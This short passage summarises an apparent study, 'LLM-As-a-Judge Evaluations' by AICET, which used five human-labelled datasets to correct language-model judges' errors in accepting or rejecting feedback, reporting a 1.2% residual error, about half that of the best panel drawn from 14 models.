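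Human labels may reduce error more than additional raters do. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* used five human-labelled datasets to estimate how often each model wrongly accepted or rejected feedback, then corrected for those errors. The largest remaining error was 1.2%, about half that of the best panel drawn from all 14 models.
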